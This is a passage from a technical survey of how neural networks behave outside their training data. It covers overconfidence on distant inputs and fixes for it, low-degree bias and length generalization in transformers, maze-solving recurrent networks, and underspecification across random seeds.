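ERMI's predictions were closer to people's in both conditions, especially in extrapolation, where its error was about half the other model's. A prior made mostly of rising lines with small offsets is therefore enough to reproduce much of what people draw.

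The result does not establish whether people acquire their prior in a similar way. Jagadish and colleagues see it as evidence that human learning is adapted to the statistics of the world, and they compared their invented problems with real data sets to support this. But the language model that invented the problems learned from text that people wrote, so the problems may reflect the relations people like to write about as well as those that exist. Applying the same training procedure with only measured data and no language model would help to separate these two influences.

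### The same line for different reasons

A person and a ReLU network could both learn the parabola of DeLosh and colleagues between 30 and 70, and both continue it downward along a line that reaches 80 at x = 99. The network's geometry forced it to end on some straight line, but the person could have drawn anything. To find out whether they gave the same answer for the same reason, we need experiments in which the network's fixed geometry and the person's changeable expectations lead to different answers.

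Wilson and colleagues had people extrapolate the same curve twice, with other curves in between, and their answers changed. A ReLU network trained from scratch on each curve can't carry anything over from the curves in between, so its two sets of answers should differ only through randomness in training. A network that keeps its weights from one curve to the next might change its answers, and so might a transformer that receives all the curves in a single input. The experiment therefore distinguishes learners with a fixed bias from those whose bias depends on experience, and the second group includes some networks as well as people.

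People and ReLU networks can also differ in how they extend repeating patterns. A ReLU network fitted to a sawtooth eventually continues in a straight line, whereas some participants who saw the sawtooth continued the teeth, and some who learned the V-shaped function continued it as a zigzag. The evidence is clearest in individual responses, because other participants drew continuations that a ReLU network could have produced.

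Even when people and networks both extrapolate along straight lines, the direction of the line can distinguish the two causes. If the targets are centered on zero, swapping a rising line for a falling one only reverses their signs, so a network whose output weights are equally likely to start positive or negative learns both lines equally well on average. People do not learn both equally well, and their chains drifted towards the rising line. Poor learning makes drift possible in both people and networks, and the learner's bias determines its direction. A chain of well-trained ReLU networks that began with a falling line should keep it, but if training stopped early, the chain would drift towards the nearly flat function that such networks start from.

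ERMI shares the human preference for rising lines, and researchers could test the cause directly by reversing the sign of the slope in half of its training problems and keeping everything else the same. If the preference disappeared, it must have come from the mix of problems. Researchers can't change a person's past experience in this way, but they can change the cover story that describes the data. Byun's participants extrapolated according to what they believed about the subject, so the same numbers under a different description can lead to different answers. A network that receives only the numbers can't use the description. A language model receives both, and an experimenter can change one while holding the other fixed.

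## Are networks overconfident or cautious on inputs far from their data?

When a network predicts only a single number, that number doesn't show how reliable the prediction is. A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and people often treat the largest, called its confidence, as a measure of reliability. For this to work, confidence should be low on inputs unlike the training data. ReLU classifiers provably have high confidence on inputs scaled up far enough, but in experiments on many shifted datasets, confidence falls.

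The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)).

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so confidence depends only on the gaps between logits. With two classes and a gap of g, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−g)).

### Scaling an input up

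Hein and colleagues prove that for almost any input x, a ReLU classifier's confidence on tx tends to 1 as t grows, provided no two classes have identical weights in any of the network's linear regions.

The proof is short. A ray from the origin eventually stays in one region, where the logit of class k is t(vₖ·x) + aₖ for some fixed weights vₖ and constant aₖ. Let class 1 have the largest value of vₖ·x. Its lead over class k is

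t(v₁ − vₖ)·x + (a₁ − aₖ).

The first term grows without limit while the second stays fixed, so every other class's probability shrinks to zero. As long as the classes' weights differ, ties for the largest value occur only if x lies on one of finitely many flat surfaces, which have zero volume.

Suppose there are two classes and one logit leads the other by 0.2t. The confidence is 0.55 at t = 1, 0.88 at t = 10 and 0.99995 at t = 50. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all logits by a fixed number, delays this rise in confidence but does not prevent it. If the logits are divided by 10, the confidence reaches 0.99995 at t = 500 instead of t = 50.

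Hein and colleagues consider their condition very weak, but it can fail in a tiny network. If one logit is relu(x) and the other is always 0, the confidence stays at 0.5 for every negative x. A wider network behaves this way if all its hidden units are off in the final region, but with one layer of 20 randomly oriented units, that happens in only about one in a million directions.

Other architectures can instead become less confident far from their data. A radial basis function network scores each class by a weighted sum of similarities to stored training inputs, and each similarity falls as e^(−γr²) with distance r. Far from all the data, every score approaches zero, so the class probabilities become nearly equal. Hein and colleagues give a formula for the distance at which this happens. For example, suppose there are ten classes, γ = 1, and the absolute differences between the weights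 of any two classes sum to at most 10. Then every probability is between 0.09 and 0.11 once the nearest training input is at least 2.2 units away.

### Confidence on unfamiliar images

Pixel values have a fixed range, so valid images cannot approach the theorem's limit. Hein and colleagues therefore measured confidence on actual images. A network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 0.99 on new digits, 0.82 on letters, 0.65 on pictures of clothing and 0.46 on smoothed noise. Confidence was lower on unfamiliar images, but still far above the 0.1 that a completely uncertain network would assign to each of the ten classes. When the researchers adjusted each pixel of the noise images by up to 0.3 of the full range to raise the confidence, the average reached 1.00.

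They also multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for the digit network and between 8 and 28 for networks trained on three other image collections. These scaled images contain pixel values outside the valid range, but when the researchers clipped the values to that range, ordinary networks still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images. Multiplying by 8 and then clipping sets about seven-eighths of the values to the maximum, which leaves a nearly white image with scattered specks.

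### Drifting towards the best constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more cautious pattern. They compared predictions with the optimal constant solution, the single output that minimizes the average training loss if the network ignores its input. This is the share of training examples in each class for an ordinary classifier, and the average target for a network trained with squared error.

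The experiments used seven image datasets and one dataset of Amazon reviews. The shifts included blurred pictures, sketches in place of photographs, and skin images of patients from a different country. The size of each shift was measured with a simple classifier trained to distinguish the test inputs from the training inputs. The classifier's average probability for the correct answer is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

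As this score rose, predictions moved closer to the best constant guess. The trend appeared with three loss functions and in both convolutional networks and transformers. Kang and colleagues call the correlation strong but present it in plots, without coefficients.

The evidence for transformers is weaker than this summary implies. It comes only from the reviews, and the researchers included only reviews that the network had misclassified in the shifted test set. Networks are usually less confident on examples they misclassify, even without a shift, so this selection may explain part of the trend.

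A classifier's predicted probabilities could become more equal merely because its outputs shrink, since logits near zero give equal probabilities. This explanation can be tested with networks trained to predict a mean and a standard deviation. Their predicted standard deviation increased on shifted inputs, which is expected if predictions move toward the best constant guess, but not if outputs shrink in general.

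Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the network's inner layers. Training aligns a layer's weights with the directions of its incoming activations on the training data. Unfamiliar inputs produce activations that point in other directions, so the layer's output depends mostly on its bias terms, the constants it adds. For example, a unit with weights (3, 4) and a bias of 1 has a sum of 26 when the activations are (3, 4). If the activations are (4, −3), which is just as long but perpendicular to the weights, the sum is 1, the bias alone.

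In digit and photograph classifiers, rotating the digits or adding noise to the photographs shrank the weighted sums in later layers. Setting the activations at a late layer to zero, so that only the bias terms contributed, gave an output close to the best constant guess. The same pattern appeared in a larger ImageNet network and in networks with and without normalization.

It is less clear why the bias terms should add up to a good guess. In a simplified two-class network, Kang and colleagues prove that the final bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples that the network separates by the smallest margin. This bias favors the more common class if those examples have the same mix of classes as the rest of the data, but the proof does not establish that they do.

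They also report exceptions. Inputs deliberately altered to fool a digit classifier produced larger activations and moved its predictions away from the constant. A network that estimated age from faces gave predictions closer to the constant when the pictures were blurred, but further from it when they contained isolated bright and dark specks. It predicted higher ages for the specked faces, perhaps because it had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles.

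### The default answer of a language model

In a pre-trained model, the default can depend on a small part of the later training data. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, which means they trained the existing model further on a narrower task. They classed a question as unfamiliar if the original model answered it poorly.

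One experiment on multiple-choice questions varied only the unfamiliar training examples. When their correct answers were spread evenly over A to D, the model's probabilities on unfamiliar test questions approached an even spread. When half the answers were B and half were C, the probabilities approached 50% for each, even though the familiar examples still used all four letters.

A trivia experiment applied this by labeling the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know". The model then gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. Assigning the same number of these labels without regard to familiarity did not produce this pattern. The default answer therefore came from the labels on the unfamiliar examples, not from how often each answer appeared overall.

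### How both findings can be true

A single network can be cautious on some unfamiliar inputs and overconfident on others. In the two-class example, an unfamiliar input with weak activations has a lead of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.55, close to the best constant guess of 0.5 for equally common classes. Multiplying that input by 50 raises the confidence to 0.99995. The theorems of Kang and colleagues cover only inputs of length at most 1, which excludes such scaling.

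Ziomek and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the neural tangent kernel. For ReLU networks with very high-dimensional inputs, this kernel is nearly constant while the input's magnitude is fairly small. Under a nearly constant kernel, all inputs are about equally similar, so the predictions can't vary much. At larger magnitudes the kernel grows, and the predictions can grow too.

But a bounded input range isn't enough to make a network cautious. Networks made near-certain predictions on the clipped noise images of Hein and colleagues, even though the pixel values were valid. Predictions drift towards a constant only on average, under the kinds of shift that Kang and colleagues tested, so a network may still be overconfident on a particular image.

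On photographs from a new source, a network's confidence will probably be lower on average, but often not low enough to flag an error. The scaling theorem matters more for measurements with no natural ceiling. If someone enters a length in millimetres where the training data used metres, the value is 1,000 times too large, and an ordinary ReLU classifier may assign its answer a probability close to 1. Language models read tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so their inputs can't be scaled up in this way.

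Layer normalization also limits where the theorem applies. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that it bounds the logits computed after it, so confidence cannot tend to 1. Batch normalization gives no such protection because it rescales with statistics from the training data. Bounded logits can still allow high confidence, since with two classes a logit lead of only 10 gives a confidence of 0.99995.

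### Choosing a cautious default

Kang and colleagues use reversion as a remedy by choosing a task whose best constant guess is cautious. Their network predicts the reward for each action: 1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best constant policy is to abstain.

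As the researchers added noise to the images, the reward predictions moved towards these averages and the system abstained more often. Its average reward exceeded that of a standard classifier, which almost never abstained, by a growing margin. This method needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs, but it works only where predictions revert to these averages.

### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues instead train networks directly for low confidence. Half of each training batch is noise images, and the loss penalizes high confidence on them. A stronger version first searches around each noise image for the image on which the network is most confident, then penalizes its confidence there. The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

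| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise training | Worst-case noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 (other everyday objects) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

The stronger version resists adjusted noise without losing accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its training on noise carries over to images of house numbers but not to CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training images.

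This training gives no guarantee far from the data, because the trained network is still a ReLU network and the theorem still applies. For the CIFAR-10 network, the median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3. For house numbers, half of the clipped noise images still received more than 95% confidence.

### Changing the limit

Two other remedies change the calculation that makes confidence tend to 1. In the first, Rashid and colleagues add a class for unfamiliar inputs, whose logit is a positively weighted sum of the last hidden layer's squared activations, plus a constant. Along a ray, the ordinary logits grow at most linearly with distance, while the added one grows quadratically. They prove that no original class's confidence can tend to 1 and that, for ReLU networks under a condition like that of Hein and colleagues, the added class eventually has the highest confidence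 along almost every ray.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, keep the original classes but replace the single set of trained weights with a Gaussian distribution centered on it. They average the predictions over this distribution. For two classes, a lead of g whose variance across the weight settings is v becomes approximately

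g / √(1 + πv/8).

Far along a ray, g and the standard deviation √v both grow in proportion to t, so the corrected lead levels off. The correction never changes which class is ahead. It works even if only the last layer's weights have a distribution, so adding it to a trained network takes little computation.

The next table shows the probability of the leading original class under both methods, for the lead of 0.2t. The Gaussian method uses a standard deviation of 0.3t. The added-class method uses logits of 0.2t and 0 for the original classes and 0.01t² − 4 for the new class.

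| Scale t | Ordinary network | Gaussian weights | Added class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.99995 | 0.74 | 0.00002 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.74 | 0 |

The added class overtakes the others only at about t = 32. The guarantee holds in the limit, but the distance at which it takes effect depends on training. The Gaussian method guarantees only that confidence approaches a limit below 1. That limit can still be close to 1 if the distribution is too narrow in some direction, and widening the distribution also lowers confidence on familiar inputs.

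Kristiadi and colleagues prove their result only for two classes. In two-class tests with noise images scaled by 100, ordinary networks' average confidence was about 99% to 100%, and the last-layer method reduced it to between 51% and 68%. But the method also lowered average confidence on familiar digits, from 99.9% to 79.4%.

With more classes, the results were mixed. On noise scaled by 2,000, the last-layer method, which needs the least compute, reduced confidence to 17.4% for the CIFAR-10 network but left it at 99.9% for the network that classifies ten digits. A version covering all the layers lowered the digit network's confidence to 55.6%. The paper concludes that all the Bayesian methods perform well in this regime, but the 99.9% result contradicts that for the last-layer method.

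### Far away is not the only problem

A remedy for overconfidence can work perfectly on inputs extremely far from the training data and still fail to detect realistic unfamiliar images. Rashid and colleagues set each method's threshold so that it accepted 95% of familiar images, then measured how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted. In the table, "far away" means noise multiplied by 10,000. The realistic columns show averages over six test sets, which include other photographs and unscaled noise.

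| Method | CIFAR-10, far away | CIFAR-10, realistic | CIFAR-100, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 100% | 51.1% | 77.2% |
| Trained for equal probabilities on other images | 100% | 11.7% | 60.2% |
| Added class with an ordinary logit | 20% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| Added class with squared activations | 0% | 6.0% | 25.9% |
| Density model of the activations | 0% | 38.0% | 66.0% |

Squaring the activations matters for inputs far from the training data but makes hardly any difference on realistic images, where the two methods that add an extra class perform similarly. Both were also trained on an extra 300,000 random images, which probably explains most of their success on realistic images. That success depends on how well the extra images represent the unfamiliar inputs that people will encounter.

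The density model instead estimates how common each pattern of activations was in training. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), which uses this approach in predicting the responses of single cells, adopts a proof that its estimate of supporting evidence falls to zero along almost every ray. The proof relies on the same final linear region as the overconfidence theorem. In that region, the network's inner representation moves ever farther from where the density was fitted, so the density falls to zero. The guarantee requires independent weight rows in that region and a sufficiently smooth density. As the table shows for a related method, such a guarantee is a poor guide to behavior on realistic images.

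In 2025, Ziomek and colleagues tested layer normalization on a regression task, where the concern is extreme predictions. They trained networks on smaller proteins to predict a measure of structural difference, then tested them on larger ones. The networks explained about 50% of the variance in the larger proteins with normalization and 31% without it. On the smaller proteins, they explained about 60% with it and 58% without. Normalization bounds the networks' outputs, which helped here but would hurt if the target kept growing.

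Lowering confidence with distance from the data is sometimes a mistake. In 2026, Rocha and colleagues studied a wave whose value depends on distance from the origin. A model that recovered the exact formula could show from the training data alone that 56.3% of the distant test points had a definite answer. Ensembles, which compare several separately trained networks, were confidently wrong on those points, while measures based on distance from the data ranked them as the most uncertain. As in the example of the two gauges, distance from the data was a poor guide to whether the data determined the answer.

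## How do networks handle combinations and lengths they never saw?

When inputs consist of discrete parts, such as a string of symbols or a list of votes, distance from the training data is a poor guide to the right output. For example, parity is −1 if an odd number of the inputs are −1, and +1 otherwise. Changing any one input reverses the answer, so every example's nearest neighbors have the opposite label. Smoothness doesn't help with such a function, so researchers instead describe a network's preferences by the degree of the functions it favors.

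Suppose every input is +1 or −1. Any function of d such inputs equals exactly one weighted sum of products of different inputs. (No powers appear, because x² is always 1.) The majority vote of three people, for example, is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) / 2.

The majority vote of three inputs, each +1 or −1, can be written as (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2. If all three are +1, this gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and if one switches to −1, it gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1. When a function of d inputs is written this way, the weight on each product is the average of the function times that product over all 2^d combinations of input values. A function's degree is the number of inputs in its largest product, so this majority vote has degree three. The parity of d inputs is the product of all of them, so it has degree d.

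### The lowest-degree fit

In the smallest interesting example, the target is x₁x₂, but x₁ is always 1 in training. Every function of the two inputs has the form

c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₁₂x₁x₂,

and it fits the training data whenever c₀ + c₁ = 0 and c₂ + c₁₂ = 1. The lowest-degree fit makes the squared weights on the largest products as small as possible, then does the same for the next largest, and so on. Here it sets c₁₂ and c₁ to zero, which leaves x₂. When x₁ = −1 the target is −x₂, so this fit is wrong on every input that training left out.

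Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, study tests of this kind, where a model trains on every input outside an excluded set and is tested only on that set. They prove that certain models reach the lowest-degree fit. Their main proof covers random features models, which are networks with one hidden layer that have fixed random incoming weights and train only the outgoing ones. In these models, gradient descent from zero finds the minimum-norm solution, as it did for the two gauges.

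Minimizing the norm favors low-degree functions because random units respond only weakly to products of many inputs. With d inputs, giving a product of k inputs a weight of c adds roughly c²dᵏ to the sum of squared outgoing weights. In the example, the minimum-norm fit minimizes c₂²d + c₁₂²d² subject to c₂ + c₁₂ = 1, so c₁₂ = 1/(d + 1). With 13 irrelevant inputs alongside the two relevant ones, c₁₂ is about 0.06, and it shrinks towards zero as more are added. If the same weight on either product added equally to the sum, each would get a weight of ½, and the output for x₁ = −1 would be zero.

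The theorem assumes that the number of relevant inputs stays fixed as d grows, and its result depends on the activation function. Units that square their input respond to pairs as strongly as to single inputs, so they are not biased toward degree one over degree two. ReLU units are biased toward degree one, but more weakly.

Abbe and colleagues also prove results for two kinds of linear network, which have several layers but no activation function. The results cover only linear targets with one input fixed at 1. That input is interchangeable with a constant, and a network with small enough initial weights learns the constant in its last bias term and gives the input almost no weight. One proof covers networks of any depth in which each input has its own chain of weights. The other covers fully connected networks with two layers, and the researchers only conjecture that the result holds for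 deeper ones.

The evidence for transformers is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained one on 15 input variables with the target x₁x₂, leaving out every example in which both x₁ and x₂ were −1. It learned a function close to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is correct for the other three pairs but gives −3 at the missing one, where the target is +1. Ordinary networks with four hidden layers and wide two-layer networks scaled to learn features also tended toward this function, but kept some weight on the product x₁x₂. Large learning rates can increase this weight.

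### Where the tendency fades

The preference for the lowest-degree fit can disappear when nearly all the inputs matter. A transformer given only four inputs was trained to predict their product, with one input fixed at 1 during training, and it almost recovered the full product. Adding a few irrelevant inputs brought back the lowest-degree fit.

The type of attention matters too. The transformer in the main experiments let every position draw on every other, but most language models use causal attention, in which a position draws only on itself and earlier positions. Abbe and colleagues tested causal attention on products of two inputs out of 16, again with one fixed at 1. The table gives the weight that remained on the product, which is 0 for the lowest-degree fit and 1 for the true target.

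| Relevant positions | Position stuck at 1 | Without positional encoding | With positional encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 15 and 16 | 15 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 15 and 16 | 16 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3 and 9 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The first row is the small example from above. With a weight of 0.55, the output for x₁ = −1 is −0.1x₂, while the target is −x₂ and the lowest-degree fit gives x₂. The same function gives different results at different positions, so degree alone is not enough to predict what a causal transformer will do.

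### Why parity fails on longer inputs

Length generalization means performing a task correctly on inputs longer than any in training. In 2022, Cem Anil and colleagues reported that language models fine-tuned on parity did this badly. In one version of their test, every example has the same number of inputs, but the training examples contain at most r values of −1, and the number of −1s serves as the length.

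Abbe and colleagues prove that exactly one function of degree r or less fits all such examples. For the parity of three inputs with r = 1, this function is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2. It correctly gives 1 when every input is +1 and −1 when one input is −1. But it gives −3 instead of 1 when two inputs are −1, and −5 instead of −1 when all three are. For the parity of k inputs, the function's average squared error is more than the square of the number of ways to choose r items from k − 1.

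This explains a failure that was already known, so Abbe and colleagues tested it in a new experiment with ordinary networks and 15 inputs. As r was lowered, the networks put less weight on the full product and more on smaller ones, as the explanation predicts, but they did not come close to the lowest-degree fit. For r = 6, that fit has an average squared error above 9 million, while the networks' squared weights added up to less than 2 at every degree.

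### Does the type of memory forecast success?

Computer scientists use the Chomsky hierarchy to rank tasks on strings by the kind of memory they require. Regular tasks, such as parity, need only a fixed amount of memory, however long the string is. Deterministic context-free tasks, such as reversing a string, need a stack, in which only the top item is accessible. Context-sensitive tasks, such as writing a string out twice, need a tape, on which every entry is accessible.

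In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained 20,910 models on 15 such tasks, using strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of 41 to 500 symbols. They counted a task as solved if the best run predicted at least 90% of the output symbols correctly. The table shows how many tasks each architecture solved.

| Architecture | Regular (of 4) | Context-free (of 4) | Context-sensitive (of 7) |
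|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network that can learn to count) | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Recurrent network with a stack | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Recurrent network with a tape | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Transformer | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and applies the same update at each step, so it can in principle process input of any length, but its memory limits the lengths it can handle. A simple recurrent network can store a string of 40 symbols well enough to reverse it, but no fixed amount of memory is enough for every length. In several cases, the learned procedure was visible inside the network. To reverse a string, for example, the stack network pushed each symbol onto its stack until the input ended, then removed them one by one.

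Transformers do not fit the ranking. They scored 52% on parity, where guessing gives 50%, but 92% on a context-sensitive sorting task. Delétang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the positional encodings, which take unfamiliar values at new lengths. They found that a transformer's first-layer activations at length 150 looked quite different from those at length 40.

Earlier theoretical work had predicted part of this pattern. It placed simple recurrent networks at the regular level, showed that LSTMs can count, and argued that transformers would not match the hierarchy. The explanations for the exceptions came afterwards. For instance, the tape network failed at multiplication, which the researchers point out needs more steps than the network takes. The scores come from the best of ten random seeds and the best settings, so they show whether an architecture can succeed at all, and a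 typical run may do much worse.

### Programs that a transformer can run

A transformer processes all positions at once through a fixed number of layers, so it is poorly suited to procedures that loop over the input. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) used this to predict which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs. They wrote programs in RASP-L, a small language without loops in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. They conjectured that a transformer will probably extend a task to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves it at every length and no shorter program fits the training data. Counting from one number to another meets this condition, because a short program can output the first number and then keep adding one until the second appears. Transformers trained on counts of up to 60 numbers remained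 almost perfect on counts of up to 150.

Sorting tasks into easy and hard is weak evidence when earlier papers have already reported many of the results. Zhou and colleagues also ran a more demanding test, in which they reformatted addition and parity problems so that short programs could solve them. Transformers that had failed on the usual formats then generalized to longer inputs on both tasks.

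The conjecture and the lowest-degree rule make different predictions for at least one function, the logical AND of all the inputs. As Zhou and colleagues expected, transformers did not learn the lowest-degree fit there. Abbe and colleagues reply that this is a boundary case, since the function has no irrelevant inputs. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) raises the separate doubt that training may not easily find a short program even when one exists, because a large transformer with random initial weights mixes many computations together.

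RASP-L has no complete formal definition, which makes it hard to prove that no RASP-L program solves a given task. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses C-RASP, whose programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition and then compare the counts. For example, a program can decide whether a string has more a's than b's by counting each. Huang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program computes parity, even if it can also use periodic information about positions, such as whether each is odd or even. With that information, a program can tell whether a string made only of a's has even length by checking the last position.

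They also prove that an idealized learner generalizes to longer inputs on every task with a C-RASP program. The learner sees all inputs up to half the maximum length and, from the transformers that fit them, picks one that is nearly the simplest. Once the maximum length is large enough, this transformer is also correct on the remaining inputs, up to the maximum length.

Huang and colleagues tested the theory by training transformers on 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with fixed memory can recognize. They found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. After training on strings of up to 50 symbols, the transformers succeeded at lengths 101 to 150 on the 13 languages with programs and failed on the other four. The languages came from a 2020 study that had already reported how transformers did on them, though the proofs do not depend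 on any experiment. The researchers also chose training settings by performance at lengths up to 100, so only the strings longer than that were a fresh test.

### How long, and how many examples?

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can compute the training length required for length generalization on C-RASP tasks in general, even for programs with two layers. For transformers that calculate with fixed precision, a bound exists, but it grows exponentially with the complexity of the task.

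In the bounded parity task, a network must accept a string if its number of a's is even and no greater than k. For any k, a C-RASP program can list the allowed counts, so the theory predicts success, yet transformers fail at values such as k = 50. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, propose that the network would need too many examples. In their analysis, the number of training strings guaranteed to be enough grows exponentially with the length of the shortest program for the task. For bounded parity, the list of allowed counts grows in proportion to k. By contrast, a program that checks for more than k a's only has to store the number k, which takes about log k digits, and transformers learn that task easily.

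This refinement came after the failure it explains. It also gives only an upper bound on the examples needed, so it can't show that a transformer with fewer examples must fail.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, ask whether to spend a fixed budget on more examples or longer ones. They consider fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings, trained on N random strings of up to K symbols from an alphabet of size s. Their bound on the error at all greater lengths is proportional to

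1 / (N × a),

where a is the probability of at least C successes in K tries that each succeed with probability 1/s. The number C limits how many lasting changes of internal state a string may have to trigger before a difference between the learned transformer and the correct one can appear. Short strings rarely trigger that many.

With two symbols and C = 10, a is about 0.001 for K = 10 and 0.59 for K = 20. Doubling the length from 10 to 20 therefore improves the bound as much as collecting 600 times as many strings. Doubling it again raises a only to about 1, less than a twofold gain, and after that adding strings helps more than lengthening them. In the paper's experiment, which tested networks on strings five times longer than those in training, training on a few long strings could beat training on many short ones with the same total number of symbols. The paper reports the prediction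 and the experiment together, so there is no outside evidence of which came first.

The guarantees all assume idealized learners, as *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) notes about C-RASP. They also consider each task in isolation. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), transformers that failed to generalize to longer inputs when trained on a string task alone succeeded when trained on a related task at the same time, which a forecast based only on the original task would have missed.

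### Have maze solvers learned a general method?

Some recurrent networks solve mazes far larger than any they trained on by repeating the same layers more times. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, examined one trained on 50,000 mazes of size 9 × 9. With 3,000 repetitions it solved every test maze, up to 99 × 99. This is weaker evidence for a general method than it seems, because the test mazes, like the training mazes, had no loops and always started at a dead end.

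Changing either property caused failures even on mazes of the original size. When the starting point could have several exits, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. Adding loops also lowered accuracy sharply, and extra repetitions did not help.

When the network got mazes with loops wrong, it left the loops in its solution. A simple method called dead-end filling makes the same mistake. It repeatedly blocks off dead ends until only the route from start to target remains, but a loop has no dead end to block. Knutson and colleagues ran this method on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, and the network's output matched the method's on 98.8% of them, including the mistakes. An earlier study and the observed failures had suggested the method, but the comparison tested it on many other mazes. Dead-end filling did not predict the network's trouble with starting points,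 since it can solve mazes whose start has several exits.

In a maze without loops, dead-end filling and a search for the shortest path always give the same answer. The training mazes had no loops, so both methods fit them equally well, just as x₂ and x₁x₂ fit equally well when every example has x₁ = 1. The two methods can give different answers in mazes with loops, so Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9 × 9 mazes with a small share of the walls opened at random. Opening 1% of the walls greatly improved overall accuracy. But as they opened more, the networks became worse at extending to larger mazes, and the researchers could not match the networks' behavior to any known method.

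Even on ordinary mazes, accuracy on larger sizes depends on details of training. *DART* (2026) reports that standard training gave 99.9% accuracy on 13 × 13 mazes but an average of 73.9% on 31 × 31 mazes, with a standard deviation of 26 points across random seeds. A different training objective raised the average on the larger mazes to 99.9%.

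## Why do equally accurate models disagree on unfamiliar inputs?

The maze networks' accuracy on large mazes varied widely with the random seed, the number that fixes a run's initial weights and the order of its training examples. Runs with different seeds usually score about the same on ordinary test data, so the difference goes unnoticed until the inputs change.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on new data from the training distribution. Underspecification matters when those models behave differently on data from other distributions.

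They separate this problem from a structural failure, in which a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data later stops working. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helps on photographs from the same source, so any network trained to be as accurate as possible there will use it and do worse on unmarked skin. With underspecification, some of the equally accurate models would work well on the new inputs, but nothing in the training procedure selects them over the others. A single shift in the inputs can both lower the models' average score through a structural failure and spread their scores out through underspecification.

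### One epidemic, several forecasts

D'Amour and colleagues give an example from a standard model of epidemics. Its two unknowns are the transmission rate β and the number of days D a patient stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. The infected share of the population peaks at 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD is the number of people each early patient infects.

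| β per day | D in days | Early growth rate per day | Share infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 | 4.5% |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.5% |

When the researchers fitted the model to early data by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting guess for D. Some forecasts fitted the early data equally well but had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. As with the two gauges, the data give only one equation for two unknowns, so the starting guess determines which solution gradient descent finds.

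Their second example uses random features models, the networks with fixed random incoming weights described earlier. When these models are very large, two that differ only in their random draw of weights have the same in-distribution error. But someone who knows one network's weights can find a small shift of the inputs that triples its error and hardly affects the other's. A different shift would do the reverse, so neither network is more robust in general.

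### Changing only the seed

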